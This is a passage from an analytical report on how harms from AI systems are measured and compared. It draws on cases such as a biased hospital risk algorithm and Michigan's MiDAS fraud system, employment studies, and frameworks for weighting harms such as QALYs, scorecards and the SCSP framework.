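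The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, without using race, on the assumption that care costs more for sicker people. It usually does, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poor transport, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors.

The researchers needed a measure of illness that didn't depend on spending, so they linked the scores to diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The mistake was to use cost as a proxy for need. An ordinary accuracy check would have missed it because the software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost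 $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

Obermeyer and colleagues then used a simulation to estimate how this affected who got help. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Better software would probably not reach 46.5%, because it would have to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used their actual ones. When the researchers trained a new version to predict chronic illness, 26.7% of its highest-risk group were Black, compared with 14.1% for a version trained the same way to predict cost.

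Doctors made the final enrollment decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that would have resulted from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

The developer, which a press report in the AI Incident Database names as Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers also offered other organisations free help to remove bias from health algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts that in 2020 Congress asked a federal agency to review health algorithms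 that use race or ethnicity. But a later study of hospital software, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, noted that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking such systems once they are in use.

The study shows convincingly that the software passed over people who needed help, but it doesn't show how much worse off they were as a result. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the gap in diabetes severity implied a 30% difference in death rates, but that describes how much sicker the Black patients were, not how many died because of the software. To estimate the harm, a hospital could compare patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that only those above it automatically got extra care. If those just below had more emergency admissions over the next year, the difference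 would be a fair estimate of the harm from missing that care.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. When a claimant's figures didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If nobody replied in time, MiDAS could record the case as fraud without staff review. The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so someone accused of wrongly claiming $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The state could take this from wages and tax refunds.

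The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%. Fraud findings in which staff had played some part were wrong less often, but still about 44% of the time.

The 93% figure is an unusually clear count of wrongful decisions, but it is a poor measure of harm. A claimant who won an appeal within a month would count the same as one who lost a tax refund, missed the rent and filed for bankruptcy. People accused by the state described bankruptcies, lost homes, damaged credit and illness brought on by stress, none of which the figure measures. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, but repaying people years later does not restore the homes they lost.

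An auditor could count some of these losses by linking the list of wrongly accused people to court records of evictions and bankruptcies. A fair comparison group would be similar people who claimed unemployment benefits in the year before MiDAS started. Without one, the auditor would blame MiDAS for money troubles that many people have after losing a job.

An error rate also leaves out people who never get a decision. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes the case of Bill Baine, who had to prove his identity to receive unemployment benefits. The face recognition service ID.me didn't recognise him. It offered a video appointment, but the screen showed a wait of 2 hours and 47 minutes that didn't change for weeks. Baine went without benefits for months. A journalist guessed that his internet connection was at fault and suggested a library in another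 town, where approval still took hours. A count of wrongful refusals would not include Baine, because no official had wrongly refused him.

In the three weeks after ID.me's introduction, the number of people receiving unemployment benefits fell by 40%. Some of those who stopped receiving them were presumably fraudsters, but nobody knows how many were people like Baine. If 100,000 people had been receiving benefits, 40,000 would have stopped. If 90% of those were fraudsters, 4,000 people would have wrongly lost their income, and if half were, 20,000 would have. An agency could estimate the real number by contacting a random sample of those who stopped and checking their claims by hand.

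### Individual, collective and societal harm

The legal scholar Natalie Smuha distinguishes three kinds of harm. Individual harm sets back the interests of a particular person, and collective harm sets back those of a group. Societal harm damages something everyone shares, such as the rule of law, and can affect people who never come into contact with the system.

A case like Michigan's could cause individual, collective and societal harm. A man whose wages the state seized suffered individual harm. Unemployed people as a group suffered collective harm if they became afraid to claim money they were entitled to. The harm is societal if residents who have never been unemployed stop trusting the state to treat them fairly. An auditor would need a different measure for each, such as bankruptcies for individual harm, the share of eligible people who claim benefits for collective harm, and surveys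 of trust for societal harm.

Thomas and Bartolo use Smuha's argument to criticise how Western countries regulate AI. Laws there tend to give rights to individuals, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, and most measures of fairness add up effects on individuals. Smuha compares the problem to pollution. A chemical plant might release a little waste each week, and someone nearby who develops asthma can rarely prove that the plant caused it. The releases can add up to serious harm even if each one does almost nothing. EU environmental law can address damage to society without waiting for a victim to prove a case, and Smuha thinks AI law needs something similar.

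Thomas and Bartolo acknowledge that a government could call criticism "disinformation", declare it a societal harm and use that to silence opponents. Societal harm is also harder to measure than individual harm. Trust in government, for example, can fall for many reasons, and there is no unaffected copy of the country to compare against. Researchers could still compare regions that adopted a system at different times.

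In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo (2016) pointed out that hospitals and courts already used AI, but that researchers had no agreed way to assess its lasting effects on people. They proposed "social-systems analysis", which covers a system's possible effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation. It also covers where the data came from and whether anyone should build the system at all. Impact assessments, which some governments now require, put part of this into practice.

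One example is software that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in general, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as needing further care. Asthma therefore looked safe from the data alone. Asking the staff how they treated patients with asthma could have revealed the problem.

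Police in Chicago used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. According to a study that Crawford and Calo cite, police became more likely to target the people it identified, but crime did not fall. A test of the algorithm's predictions would not have shown either result.

Social-systems analysis is more a list of good questions than a method. Crawford and Calo don't explain how to weigh the answers or when to stop asking, so two teams could study the same system and reach different conclusions. It is most useful at the start of a study, for deciding which people and records to examine.

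### People who label data and moderate content

Developers rarely report on the workers behind their models, so most evidence about these workers' health comes from lawsuits and outside surveys. In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators filed medical reports on 144 people with a court in Nairobi. A psychiatrist had diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder and judged about four-fifths of the cases severe. The moderators had worked for Sama, a contractor whose staff also labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI.

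These are serious diagnoses made by a doctor, so they are stronger evidence than self-reported scores. They can't be used to estimate how common these conditions are among moderators in general, because all 144 people had joined the lawsuit and volunteered for an assessment, and moderators who felt well had less reason to do either.

In 2024, Ruth Spence and colleagues at Middlesex University reported a survey of moderators conducted outside a lawsuit. Moderators who saw distressing material more often had more psychological distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, which people can develop from witnessing others' suffering. The link was weaker among those with supportive colleagues. One would expect symptoms to increase with exposure if the material causes the harm. But people in distress may remember more of what they saw, and a survey of current staff misses anyone who left because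 of the work.

A stronger study would assess recruits before their first shift and follow them after they leave. It would compare them with people the same contractor hired at the same time for ordinary customer service, since low pay, night shifts and strict targets can also make people ill. It would report results for moderators separately from those for people who label street signs or receipts, whose main problem may be irregular pay. Contractors would have to cooperate, and many make their staff sign confidentiality agreements.

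### Exposure scores and payrolls

For workers whose jobs may change, the most common measure is an exposure score, which rates how many of a job's tasks AI could do or speed up. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, explain how a widely used score works. A task counts fully if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so. Roughly:

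exposure = (tasks AI could speed up alone + ½ × tasks that need extra software) ÷ all tasks

Suppose a bookkeeper has ten equally important tasks. If AI could speed up four by itself and another four with extra software, her exposure score is (4 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6, counting each of the second four as half. The score is closer to a measure of hazard than of harm, and it doesn't mean she has a 60% chance of losing her job. Her firm might need fewer bookkeepers, or it might cut its prices, attract more clients and hire another.

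Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, tracked employment using records from the payroll company ADP, which covered between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. Since November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, employment had grown by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

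Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Most of the 19% gap came from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs to AI. A survey of workers can miss this gap because someone who was never hired has no lost job to report. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% said they had won a promotion or other advancement related to it.

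Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found that in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries, counted state by state. Again, the main cause was a fall in hiring.

These studies count jobs, but researchers have to follow individuals to show what became of the people who missed out. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) rated each college subject by the exposure scores of the jobs its graduates had usually entered, then linked graduates to records of their employment and earnings. They report that among graduates of the most exposed tenth of subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13%. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors*, explains that about half of the lost earnings came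 from lower pay within the same industries, and the other half from graduates moving into worse-paid industries, such as restaurants and shops. The gaps shrink over time but don't close within the period studied.

| Measure | Recent result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure score | Rates tasks, not people | Whether anyone is worse off |
| Survey of workers | About 3% say they lost a job to AI | Jobs that companies never advertised |
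| Payroll records | Employment of exposed workers aged 22–25 is 19% below their less exposed peers' | What happened to people who weren't hired |
| Graduates' earnings records | First earnings down 13% in the most exposed subjects | How much of the fall AI caused |
| Unemployment rate | No significant rise among recent graduates in summer 2026 | Graduates in jobs below their qualifications |

The last row comes from *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). Their result held even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The result need not contradict the earnings study, because a computer science graduate who waits tables still counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu also looked at recent graduates as a whole, and a fall in one tenth of subjects might hardly change that average.

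The evidence that these losses happened is stronger than the evidence that AI caused them. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, reports that economists at the Dallas Fed think AI has played a part. But Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, notes that earnings in the most exposed subjects had begun to weaken before ChatGPT, and that technology companies had already started to cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap they measured persists when they exclude technology firms or computer jobs, and that rising interest rates don't explain it. But the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators, not proof of cause.

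Meng and Chen offer the most useful check, because they applied the same exposure scores to earlier recessions. By the end of 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to older workers and other industries. By the same measure, it fell by about 15% in the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% in that of 2008–09. Employers can evidently stop hiring young people for these jobs for reasons other than generative AI. However, exposed industries also cut older workers in the earlier recessions and have not clearly done so this time.

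Comparing companies that adopt AI with companies that don't would come closer to isolating AI's effect. Meng and Chen cite an American study of this kind that found adopters hired junior staff more slowly, and a Danish one that found no such effect on people early in their careers. Even this comparison can mislead, because a shortage of money may lead a company both to adopt AI and to stop hiring.

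## Can different harms be put on one scale?

Suppose an auditor had reliable figures for bankruptcies among wrongly accused benefit claimants, lost earnings among graduates, and delusions among chatbot users. She still wouldn't know which problem to tackle first, because the figures are in different units. With a common scale, a regulator could rank such risks and a hospital could compare two products that fail in different ways. Either could also weigh a system's harms against its benefits.

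*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses one scale for different kinds of harm. In the study, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with each level defined separately for ten areas of harm. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which equates one death with $100,000. "Substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million, which equates one casualty with about $1 million. The amount of money treated as equivalent to harming one person therefore differs tenfold between the two levels, probably unintentionally.

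Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might belong with 100 million deaths, not 1 million. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if current practices continue. But the team warns that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% threshold.

### How a weight can decide the answer

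Suppose two AI systems have the same number of users. System A causes 100 mild harms, such as a week of poor sleep, and 1 severe harm, such as a stay in a psychiatric hospital. System B causes 20 mild harms and 5 severe ones. To compare the totals, someone has to decide how many mild harms a severe one is worth:

total harm = mild harms + (weight × severe harms)

| Weight of a severe harm | System A | System B | Worse system |
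|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 70 | A |
| 20 | 120 | 120 | Neither |
| 50 | 150 | 270 | B |

The two systems are equally harmful if one severe harm counts as much as 20 mild ones, and B is worse at any higher weight. Two people who set the weight at 40 and 500 would therefore both conclude that B is worse. To rank the systems, they need to agree only on whether the weight is above or below 20. If one system caused fewer harms of both kinds, they wouldn't need a weight.

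### A scorecard without a total

Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, begin with what makes a human life go well. Their report, funded by the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence at Northwestern University, builds on the capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed to judge whether people in a country are better off. A capability is something a person is really free to do or be, whether or not they choose it. The report lists 12:

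- a full life, bodily health and bodily integrity
- imagination and thought, sensation, emotion, and practical reason (the ability to plan one's own life)
- affiliation with other people, care for other species, and play
- control over one's material conditions, and a healthy natural environment

An evaluator first identifies the field in which an AI system will operate and the goals of that field. The next steps are to choose the capabilities closest to those goals and find an established measure for each. The results go on a "Human Impact Scorecard", which has a row for each measure and uses words where no good number exists. In one example with invented figures, a security agency is choosing between two face recognition products:

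| Measure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life saved, adjusted for quality | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Change in how safe people feel | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Discomfort about privacy, out of 10 | 7 | 3 |

The buyer can see what she would give up with each product, but she still has to decide how much privacy a gain in safety is worth. In an easier example from the report, a company is deciding whether extra staff should clean data or train a model that predicts reoffending, and cleaning data gives better results on every row. For harder cases, Jenkins and Nericcio point to existing methods for decisions with several criteria, but combining scores is outside the scope of their project.

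They set four requirements for a measure of impact:

- It must track things that matter to well-being, even if they are hard to count.
- It must have enough detail that people can't satisfy it by ticking boxes.
- It must not rely too heavily on a single measure of what is good.
- It must rest on a defensible moral theory.

The first requirement is a response to evidence that easy measures can miss what people care about. Jenkins and Nericcio cite research in which people in severe poverty tended to describe their chief concerns as powerlessness, shame and humiliation, more than physical pain.

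A scorecard still involves some weighting, because anything left off it has a weight of zero. In the report's medical example, a hospital compares software that detects eye disease in people with diabetes. The scorecard's rows cover life expectancy, treatment success and staff time, so a false alarm counts as three hours of staff time, and the patient's fear of going blind is left out.

### Ranks without amounts

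People often agree that one harm is worse than another without agreeing how much worse. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) therefore try to compare harms using only their order of severity. They analysed 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public incident collection. Each annotation gives a category of harm and the group harmed.

The team ranked nine groups by how serious it is when they are harmed, from artists and content creators (1) to the general public (9). For each category of harm, they then drew a curve, with the cumulative share of cases along the bottom and the group's rank, divided by nine, up the side. The score, called AIH, is the area under this curve, ℓ(x):

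AIH = ∫₀¹ ℓ(x) dx

Vei and colleagues adapted this from the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, and they interpret a high score as harm concentrated among the most severely affected. Because straight lines join the points on the curve, the formula can be simplified:

AIH = (average rank of the groups harmed − ½) ÷ number of groups

The next table gives some of their results, with the lowest and highest scores each category could receive if the groups were ordered differently.

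| Category of harm | AIH | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21–0.78 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19–0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35–0.67 |

Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need urgent attention, but they ranked the people harmed rather than the injuries. Vulnerable groups have a rank of 7, so the death of a disabled person would count for less than a misleading political advert seen by the general public. Vei and colleagues call this order illustrative and invite users to choose their own. The choice strongly affects the results, since political harm scored 0.85 when the highest score possible under any order was 0.86.

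The team tested whether the results were stable by making up to five random changes to the order and, separately, deleting up to 80% of the annotations. The same categories stayed at the top and bottom. These tests show that small disagreements about the order don't matter much, but they are less reassuring to someone who would put vulnerable people first and the general public last.

The simplified formula also shows that AIH doesn't measure concentration. If every case in a category harmed artists, the harm would be as concentrated as it could be, but the category would get the lowest possible score, 0.06. A category with half its cases at rank 1 and half at rank 9 would score 0.5, and so would one with every case at rank 5. Averaging the ranks treats the steps between them as equal, which is the assumption the team wanted to avoid.

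Systems A and B show why ranks are a poor substitute for amounts. If mild harms have rank 1 and severe harms rank 2, the ranks add up to 102 for A and 30 for B, so A looks worse. But the average rank is 1.01 for A and 1.2 for B, which makes B look worse. Adding the ranks counts a severe harm as exactly two mild ones, although nobody decided that it should. Averaging them ignores how many people each system harmed.

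### Pairing harms with benefits

SCSP's *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023) covers benefits as well. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy organisation, developed it with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to help regulators decide which uses of AI deserve their attention. It has ten pairs of categories:

| Harm | Benefit |
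|---|---|
| Physical injury | Physical health |
| Emotional or psychological injury | Emotional or psychological health |
| Opportunity loss | Opportunity access |
| Economic loss | Economic access |
| Liberty loss | Liberty protection |
| Privacy loss | Privacy protection |
| Negative environmental impact | Positive environmental impact |
| Manipulation | Incentivization (encouraging beneficial choices) |
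| Social detriment | Social improvement |
| Operational degradation | Operational improvement |

For a companion chatbot, a regulator would find addiction on the harm side of the second pair and companionship on the benefit side. The regulator can score each harm from 1 to 5 on four severity factors: how acute it is, how widely it spreads, how unequally it falls and how long it lasts. Another four factors concern likelihood: how probable the harm is, how often it happens, how hard it is to detect in time and how hard it is for people to opt out. SCSP suggests combining them like this:

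harm magnitude = (severity total ÷ 20) × (likelihood total ÷ 20)

If addiction scored 13 for severity and 12 for likelihood, its magnitude would be 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39. The regulator can then average the harms in each category, do the same for benefits, and give more weight to the categories that matter most in a particular sector. SCSP advises on when a category should count for more. For example, the weight for privacy depends on whether the system stores personal data. But SCSP doesn't supply the weights themselves, so two regulators could reach opposite conclusions from the same scores. It does recommend that regulators record their reasoning and publish a register of the systems they have assessed.

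SCSP warns that a score of 4 doesn't mean exactly twice as much as a 2, but its formulas add and multiply the scores as though it did. Averaging can also make a system look safer when a regulator finds another risk. If a system has one serious physical risk with a magnitude of 0.8, and the regulator then notices a minor one with a magnitude of 0.1, the average falls to 0.45. A weighted sum would avoid this, and SCSP allows one. It also says that a single harm can be enough to justify a regulator's attention.

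The harm and benefit scores aren't on the same scale either. Benefits have only two likelihood factors, probability and frequency. A certain and constant benefit scores 10 out of 10 for likelihood, while an equally certain and constant harm scores 12 out of 20 if people can easily detect and avoid it. There may be good reasons to treat avoidable harms as less serious, but a regulator who subtracts one total from the other should know that the formula already gives those harms a lower score.

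### How health economists weigh years of life

Health economists have used a common scale for decades. They multiply the length of a person's life by its quality to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years at 80% of full health count as 8 QALYs. In the UK, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses the cost of each extra QALY to help decide which treatments the National Health Service should pay for.

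The quality weights usually come from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression (*Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*). Full health has a value of 1 and death a value of 0, and some states have negative values because people judged them worse than being dead.

These values are based on what members of the public say they would give up for better health. For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026), interviewers used the time trade-off method with a representative sample of UK adults to value 102 health states. The sample was 1,200 people, according to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes*. In the simplest form of the method, someone imagines living for ten years with a health problem and says how many years in full health would be just as good. If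 the answer is eight, that health state has a value of 0.8.

Most of these people have to imagine illnesses they have never had. Asking patients instead also has a weakness. People can get used to bad circumstances and rate them highly, as Jenkins and Nericcio note about surveys of well-being.

Weights like these can also go out of date. NICE's previous set came from the 1990s, and NICE argued that people probably value different aspects of health now. In August 2026 NICE confirmed that it would adopt a new set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a page from the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade body. Becaris Publishing reports that anxiety, depression and problems with usual activities count for more in the new weights.

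ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) reports a substantial and uneven effect when researchers applied the new weights to 39 of NICE's past decisions. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* predicts that treatments that extend life will do better on average than those that improve its quality. The weights have changed, but the treatments and the patients' symptoms are the same.

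QALYs could work for some AI harms. If a chatbot makes someone's depression worse, so that their quality of life falls from 0.9 to 0.8 for six months, they lose 0.05 QALYs. But the EQ-5D has no question about liberty or privacy. If the state wrongly accused a man of fraud, the harm would appear in the results only if the accusation affected him in other ways, for example by making him anxious or stopping him from working. Jenkins and Nericcio similarly argue that, for software that helps judges sentence criminals, it is unclear what should replace health in the calculation.

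### Who bears the harm

Suppose a chatbot contributes to the death of a 40-year-old who would have had another 40 years in full health, a loss of 40 QALYs. Another chatbot worsens the depression of 800 people by the amount in the last example, which is also a loss of 40 QALYs. Many people would still think the death was worse.

A total also doesn't show whether the same people are harmed repeatedly. System A's 100 mild harms could fall on 100 people or on 5 people 20 times each. Jenkins and Nericcio object that QALYs do not account for such questions of justice. They argue that in many countries a policy that maximises QALYs could favour White patients, who tend to have better access to care and so may gain more from treatment. An evaluator can report results for each group separately, or give extra weight to harms to people who are already badly off. The second option requires the evaluator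 to justify another weight.

Another objection to subtracting benefits from harms is that the people who benefit may not be the people harmed. A patient who accepts the side effects of a drug hopes to gain from it herself. But if Michigan's fraud detection system had saved taxpayers more money than its false accusations cost the claimants, it would count as a net benefit even though some claimants lost their homes. Jenkins and Nericcio note that on some theories of rights, no amount of good can justify violating a right.

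Ignoring benefits would also be a mistake. Rama Elluru, a senior director at SCSP, says in Axios' *A new way to classify powerful AI* (2023) that failing to gain AI's benefits is "a big harm in itself". If a hospital withdraws software that saves ten patients for every one it kills, more patients will die. The hospital can reasonably keep the software while it looks for a safer version, but it should still record each death the software causes as a harm. If it reports only a net nine lives saved, nobody can see whom the software fails or whether the next version does better.

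### Harms that may not be comparable

Some philosophers think certain values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure them. Jenkins and Nericcio give the example of software that removes abusive comments from social media. It might prevent suicides, but it might also delete legitimate speech, and if it worked badly in some languages, it could damage political debate in the countries where they are spoken. Putting these effects on one scale would require deciding how many deleted posts equal one death, which is hard to do.

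Two harms might be hard to compare because they are about equally bad, rather than because they are incommensurable. One way to check is to make one of them slightly worse. Suppose someone can't decide whether it is worse to break a wrist or to have their medical records published. If the two were exactly equal, adding a bruise to the broken wrist should make that the worse harm. If the person still can't decide, the harms aren't exactly equal for them, although the person may just be too unsure of their own values to notice a small difference.

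Jenkins and Nericcio suggest that averages over large populations could help. Averages can reduce uncertainty about how many suicides the software prevents and how many posts it wrongly deletes, but they don't establish how many wrongful deletions would be as bad as one suicide. People can still make some comparisons without that number, since almost everyone would accept a few wrongly deleted jokes to prevent a hundred suicides. Closer cases are harder, and giving every case a precise score hides which ones are close.

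### The weights people already use

The main reply to all these objections is that people make these trade-offs whether or not they write them down. A regulator who bans system B and allows system A, purely because of the harm they cause, has treated a severe harm as worse than 20 mild ones. Nobody deliberately chose the weights in ImpactBench, but its ranking of two models at avoiding undesirable behaviour depends on whether every metric or every benchmark counts equally.

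Courts and legislatures also put dollar amounts on harms that seem impossible to price. Jenkins and Nericcio report that California compensated wrongly convicted people at $140 for each day in prison, or $51,100 a year, while Missouri paid $50 a day, or $18,250 a year. Few people think either sum matches the value of a year of freedom, but because the figures are public, a released prisoner in Missouri can point to California's and ask for more.

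NICE's limit on what it will normally pay for a QALY can be challenged in the same way. NICE (2025) announced that the standard range would change to between £25,000 and £35,000. DIA Global Forum notes that the announcement came alongside news of a trade deal between the UK and the United States. People who think trade policy is a bad reason to change the value of a year of health can dispute a specific number.

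The reply doesn't fully answer people who refuse to trade some harms at all. Someone who holds that a state must never imprison an innocent person is following a rule that no weight, however large, can describe. Strictly applied, though, that rule would close every criminal court, since all courts sometimes convict innocent people. Most people who defend such rights accept some risk of violating them, and measurement can inform how much risk they accept. Other critics would rather settle such matters through governance than evaluation.

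A published weight may also look more scientific than it is. Evaluators can reduce this risk by reporting each kind of harm separately and stating the weight at which their conclusion would change. For systems A and B, they would report the four counts of harm and the break-even weight of 20.

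## Who decides what counts as harm, and how much evidence is enough?

Someone has to decide which harms to look for before anyone can weigh them against one another. Developers and academic researchers have mostly made that choice themselves, by drawing up lists such as the seven base-level categories. *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (Berman, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) objects both to the lists and to who controls them. The paper is a short "provocation" and presents no new data.

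### The case against standard lists of harm

Berman and colleagues hold that nobody can measure an effect on society without a theory of how it comes about. For example, a count of stereotypes in a model's answers is evidence of discrimination only if reading stereotypes changes how people treat one another. Evaluators rarely state their theory, so Berman and colleagues look for it in taxonomies, the lists of harms that evaluators use to decide what to test.

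Many of these lists are organised by technology. Researchers have written separate taxonomies for language models, image generators and speech generators, which implies that harm comes mainly from the type of software and that its developers should deal with it. Berman and colleagues invite readers to imagine taxonomies for different social settings instead. One for benefits offices might include messages that nobody reads and penalties of four times the debt. Both made things worse for people in Michigan, and a test of how accurately MiDAS compared two sets of figures would not have detected them.

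A standard list also leads evaluators to focus on harms they can detect in a model by itself, because a system like ChatGPT has too many uses for anyone to study them all. Listing "community erasure" and "intellectual property" as separate items encourages developers to trade one off against the other.

Berman and colleagues would start from three different premises:

- Effects on society depend on the application and the setting, so predictions are hard to make or verify, and every list is incomplete.
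- Some effects have no common unit.
- Choosing what to measure is a use of power, because a standard measure makes some concerns look legitimate and leaves others out.

Berman and colleagues' main example is the effort to make language models work equally well in every language. An evaluator who finds that a model does badly in Māori may recommend collecting more Māori text. But some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their cultural knowledge, including language data, so that they can pass it on to later generations. Closing the performance gap could reduce that control, and the gap doesn't measure this loss. Berman and colleagues think the communities should lead the decision because developers are badly placed to make it.

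They conclude that governance should come first, meaning that the people a system affects should help decide how it is used and be able to hold its owners to account. Berman and Cooper (2024), in *On the limits of evaluation*, similarly argue that many problems of measuring societal impact are really problems of governance. They cite a review that found several hidden assumptions in AI evaluation, including that consequences are what matter and that numbers can express them. Someone who thinks Michigan wronged a claimant by accusing her without a hearing, even if she got her money back within a week, doesn't share the first assumption.

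### Can governance work without measurement?

People can sometimes act to prevent harm without measuring it first. Michigan could have required staff to speak to a claimant before recording fraud, and it would not have needed an error rate to justify that rule. Likewise, a Māori community doesn't need to see a benchmark before refusing to share its recordings.

But people who govern a system have to know what it is doing. Michigan's agency learned how often its automatic fraud findings were wrong only by reviewing the cases. A council of claimants with the power to stop MiDAS would have needed the same information. Researchers likewise found the bias in the hospital software by comparing its scores with medical records.

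Berman and colleagues accept that taxonomies and other evaluation tools can be useful to those who govern. They also call for monitoring of systems in use, which is a form of measurement. Their argument is therefore mainly against predicting harm from a general list and against letting the developer decide which harms matter.

Berman and colleagues overstate the difficulty of predicting harm. Nobody can foresee everything a hospital will do with a model, but one that gets drug doses wrong will be dangerous in most hospitals. Researchers can also test a prediction such as "warmer chatbots lead people to put off seeing a doctor". Berman and colleagues also suggest that stakeholders or governments should lead governance, but in Michigan and the Netherlands the government was running the system that harmed people. They leave practical recommendations to others, so they don't explain who would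 speak for a community whose members disagree.

### When an impact assessment hides the harm

In an algorithmic impact assessment, an organisation sets out how a system might affect people and what it will do about the risks. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Kozlowska, 2021) summarises a 2021 paper by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, who argue that the "impacts" in these assessments are only proxies for harm and can hide it.

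Kozlowska, a sociologist who worked on Microsoft's Ethics & Society team, gives the example of a company that allows its face recognition model's accuracy to differ by up to 10% between groups. The assessment records whether the model stays within that limit, but not the distress of people the model repeatedly fails to recognise, or any money they lose.

Suppose an office uses such a model to unlock its front door, and each employee scans their face once a day. If the model recognises older white men 98% of the time and young Black women 89% of the time, it meets the fairness target. Over 250 working days, it would fail to recognise a typical older white man 5 times and a typical young Black woman 27 or 28 times. If the employer docks pay for lateness, she would also lose money. Someone who read only the assessment would know that the system had met its target, but not how its failures affected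 employees.

Metcalf and colleagues propose measures as close as possible to the harm. Here, that would mean counting lockouts and lost pay and asking employees how the failures affected them. They also want an accountability forum, a body that can make the company change its system. Without one, the company could record the lost pay and do nothing. The forum would also need these measures, because the 9-point gap alone would give it no reason to act.

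There is no objective test of whether an assessment covers everything. The assessment's quality depends on which experts take part, and Kozlowska notes that few product teams include psychologists or social scientists.

### What evaluators expect to find

Evaluators' backgrounds may affect which harms they look for. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) describes teaching AI ethics to staff at a prominent AI organisation. Some staff worried most about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, while others worried about bias and people relying too much on AI. Their arguments often resembled opposing stories in the press.

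That is one teacher's impression of one organisation. De Miguel Velazquez plans to test it by surveying and interviewing people who build and evaluate AI, but the paper is a research proposal and has no findings yet. It cites De Miguel Velazquez's earlier work on reported incidents, in which 69% of harms arose when people interacted with AI. It contrasts this with the share of safety evaluations that examine such interactions, which is below 10%. The 69% may partly reflect which harms people report.

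The proposal also compares how three academic fields understand harm. The last column below applies each approach to Michigan.

| Field | How it tends to see harm | Usual methods | What it might notice about MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | A technical failure or bias | Benchmarks, attempts to make a system misbehave | How often the software was wrong |
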